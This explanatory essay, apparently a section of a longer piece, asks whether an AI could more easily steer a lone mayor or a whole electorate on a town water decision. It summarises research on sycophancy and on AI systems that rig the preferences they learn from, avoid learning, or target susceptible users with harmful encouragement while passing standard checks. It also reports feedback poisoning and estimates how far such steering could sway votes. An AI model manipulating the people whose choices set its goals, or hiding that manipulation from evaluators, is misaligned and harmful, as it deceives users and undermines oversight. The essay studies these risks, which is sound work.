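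Researchers disagree about where sycophancy comes from. The usual explanation is that people rate agreeable answers highly and training on their ratings reinforces them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of models and concluded that it arises mainly before the ratings are used, when models learn from large bodies of text and from example answers. If so, a model could flatter the mayor even if its developer never used her ratings.

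### Why one person may be harder to steer

The mayor has much more reason than an ordinary voter to check what she hears. In an evenly split town, a voter has about a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the referendum, while the mayor decides for certain. If they care equally about the result, an hour spent studying reservoirs is worth about 100 times as much to her as to the voter.

A mayor who has worked on water supply for years also has more knowledge to weigh a new argument against, just as American voters already knew a lot about Donald Trump when chatbots discussed him with them. She can also ask an engineer for a second opinion. The engineer can challenge the argument, as an organized opponent does in a referendum, unless he asks the same AI system.

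These are reasons to expect a difference, but they don't show how large it is. No published experiment seems to compare how far the same AI moves an official with how far it moves the public that official serves. The evidence on flattery comes mostly from ordinary users, and *Invisible Saboteurs* studied novices, whom sycophantic models misled. An official with many decisions to make may also be a novice on most of them.

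A collective does have a better chance of noticing that it is being steered. If each caller has a 1% chance of recognizing that the help line is slanted, the chance that at least one of 500 callers will do so is over 99%, and that caller can tell a newspaper. The mayor alone would be less likely to notice, even if her expertise raised her chance from 1% to 30%. This advantage applies only to influence that an individual can recognize. No single caller can tell that the help line mentions the cost of the reservoir slightly more often than it should.

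### Systems that influence the people they learn from

Unlike a campaign, an AI that learns its goals from people may start influencing them without anyone intending it, because some answers are easier for it to satisfy than others. Such a system gains more by steering a value source that is easier to steer, and the theory of riggable learning from Armstrong and colleagues lets us compare the incentives. Suppose the system gets a reward of 10 if the town chooses patching and 1 if it chooses the reservoir, as in their example of the banker and the doctor. Steering a randomly drawn voter raises patching's chance by 2 points and gains the system 0.18 on average, while steering an evenly split referendum raises it by 19 points and gains 1.7.

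It may even accept a loss under every goal it could end up with. In one version of the example, the child loses 1 point of reward by asking the mother, whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because the 9 points left from banking exceed the 1 point for becoming a doctor.

In a small simulated world, Armstrong and colleagues also found agents that avoided learning. One agent could predict that both parents would say "doctor". But until it asked one of them, it treated both careers as equally likely to be right, so it avoided the parents and went for the money. It expected a reward of 4.9, but its reward under the parents' actual wishes was −0.1. The equivalent in the town would be a system that expects the reservoir to win and finds reasons to postpone the vote.

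Their remedy is to define the goal by a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened otherwise. In their example, an agent told to maximize whatever someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time has a reason to write the note itself. If it is instead told to maximize what someone would have written if nobody had switched it on, it can still write a note, but this no longer affects its goal. The town could likewise tell its system to carry out whichever project would have won if the help line had stayed silent.

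Someone would have to find out which project that is. A poll taken before the system is used might help, but *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) stresses that the context of a decision shapes people's preferences and that polls seldom capture them objectively. The town might have answered differently if the poll had mentioned the roadworks.

A goal fixed in advance also has a drawback. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* considers Bob, who doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. A system that maximizes his total satisfaction over time, scored by his preferences at each moment, will convert him, because losing 100 points at first lets it gain 100 points every time afterwards. A system that sticks to Bob's original preferences won't show him conspiracy theories.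 But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, that system will keep showing them to him permanently, which the paper calls reward lock-in.

The paper compares eight ways of defining what an AI should do when preferences change. Each either rewards undesirable influence or is so cautious that the AI should do nothing in many situations. The town faces the same choice. If it counts only opinions formed before the help line existed, it ignores people who changed their minds after learning something true from a call. If it keeps the right to change the system's goals later, Armstrong and colleagues expect the learning process will almost certainly be riggable.

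*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate them for better ratings, without anyone asking for it. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognize them and encouraged them in harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no change. The models were small and the simulated users were also language models, so the experiment shows that such targeting can happen, but not how often it happens with real people.

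If an AI could persuade 2% of the town to take either side, and half of them already favoured patching, finding them would let it raise support for patching by 1 percentage point. This would change the decision of a randomly drawn decision-maker 1% of the time, and the result of an evenly split referendum about 10% of the time. The other 98% could truthfully report that the help line had treated them well.

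Williams and colleagues also give a reason why a known individual is easier to steer than a crowd. A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, but it does have information about a user it is talking to. A secret ballot gives voters some of the same protection as annotators, because the AI has access only to vote totals and can't learn which conversation changed a vote. A mayor's decision is public, so the AI can connect it to everything it told her.

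The same concern applies to assistants that adapt to one person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favours such assistants, warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what users want towards its own objectives and then appears to be serving their wishes. Training on feedback from everyone avoids dependence on one person, but a small minority can still have disproportionate influence, as with the groups of seven. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small volume of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to make a model spread incorrect information.

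### From campaigns to votes on an AI's goals

Nearly all the evidence on electorates comes from contests between candidates or over public policies. A vote on what an AI should do might have no party labels, few voters with settled opinions and no organized opponent, so ballot measures are the closer comparison. Campaign contact moved about 3 voters in 100 on ballot measures, compared with about 1 in 800 late in general elections.

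Two of these differences, the lack of party labels and the lack of settled opinions, don't favour either answer, because they also make a mayor deciding what an AI should do easier to persuade. If $p_1$ and $\delta$ both rise tenfold, the comparison between them stays the same. The lack of an opponent matters more for the collective, because public opposition is one of its main defences, while a mayor can still ask her engineer.

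Unfamiliar questions are also harder to forecast, so a given shift in votes is less likely to change the majority result. If the forecast error is 10 points instead of 4, the probability density at an even split falls from 10 to 4, and the average ballot-measure effect of 3.2 points flips the result about 13% of the time. That is still four times the effect on a randomly drawn voter, and ten times the chance that the average late contact flips an evenly split general election with the smaller error.

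Voters would also need someone to explain the options. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) want the public to have a say at many stages of AI development, from collecting data to setting training objectives, but they point out that most people affected by AI are unlikely to be experts on it. People would have to work out what they want by deliberating together, or leave the decision to intermediaries such as advocacy groups and regulators. If ten intermediaries decide, an influencer needs to persuade six at most. Each is probably harder to persuade than an ordinary voter, but an AI could give all ten its full attention.

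Members of a deliberating group can correct each other, but they may also pass on what an AI told one of them. The risk is greatest when voters rely on an AI to explain a choice about that AI's own goals. No campaign in these studies both briefed the voters and carried out the result.

The analogy with ballot measures could weaken if such votes became common, because parties would probably take sides and voters could then follow their party. People may also discount what an AI tells them about itself, although the experiment with warnings about ChatGPT suggests that they would discount only part of it.

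| Condition | The collective is easier to steer | One person is easier to steer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result of the vote | Close to the threshold, with a reliable forecast | Lopsided, or very hard to predict |
| The one decision-maker | Expert, well advised and already decided | Undecided, short of time and reliant on the AI |
| Contact | The AI talks to most voters until they vote | The AI reaches few voters but talks to the decision-maker every day |
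| Direction of influence | The same for all voters | Different for each voter, so the effects cancel |
| Opposition | Nobody notices the slant or answers it | Opponents answer in public, while the decision-maker hears only the AI |
| Feedback to the AI | It can link votes to conversations | The ballot is secret, while the one person's decisions are visible |
| Voting rule | A small group can force the result, or the AI's option wins by default | The AI's option needs a large supermajority or has to win again after persuasion fades |
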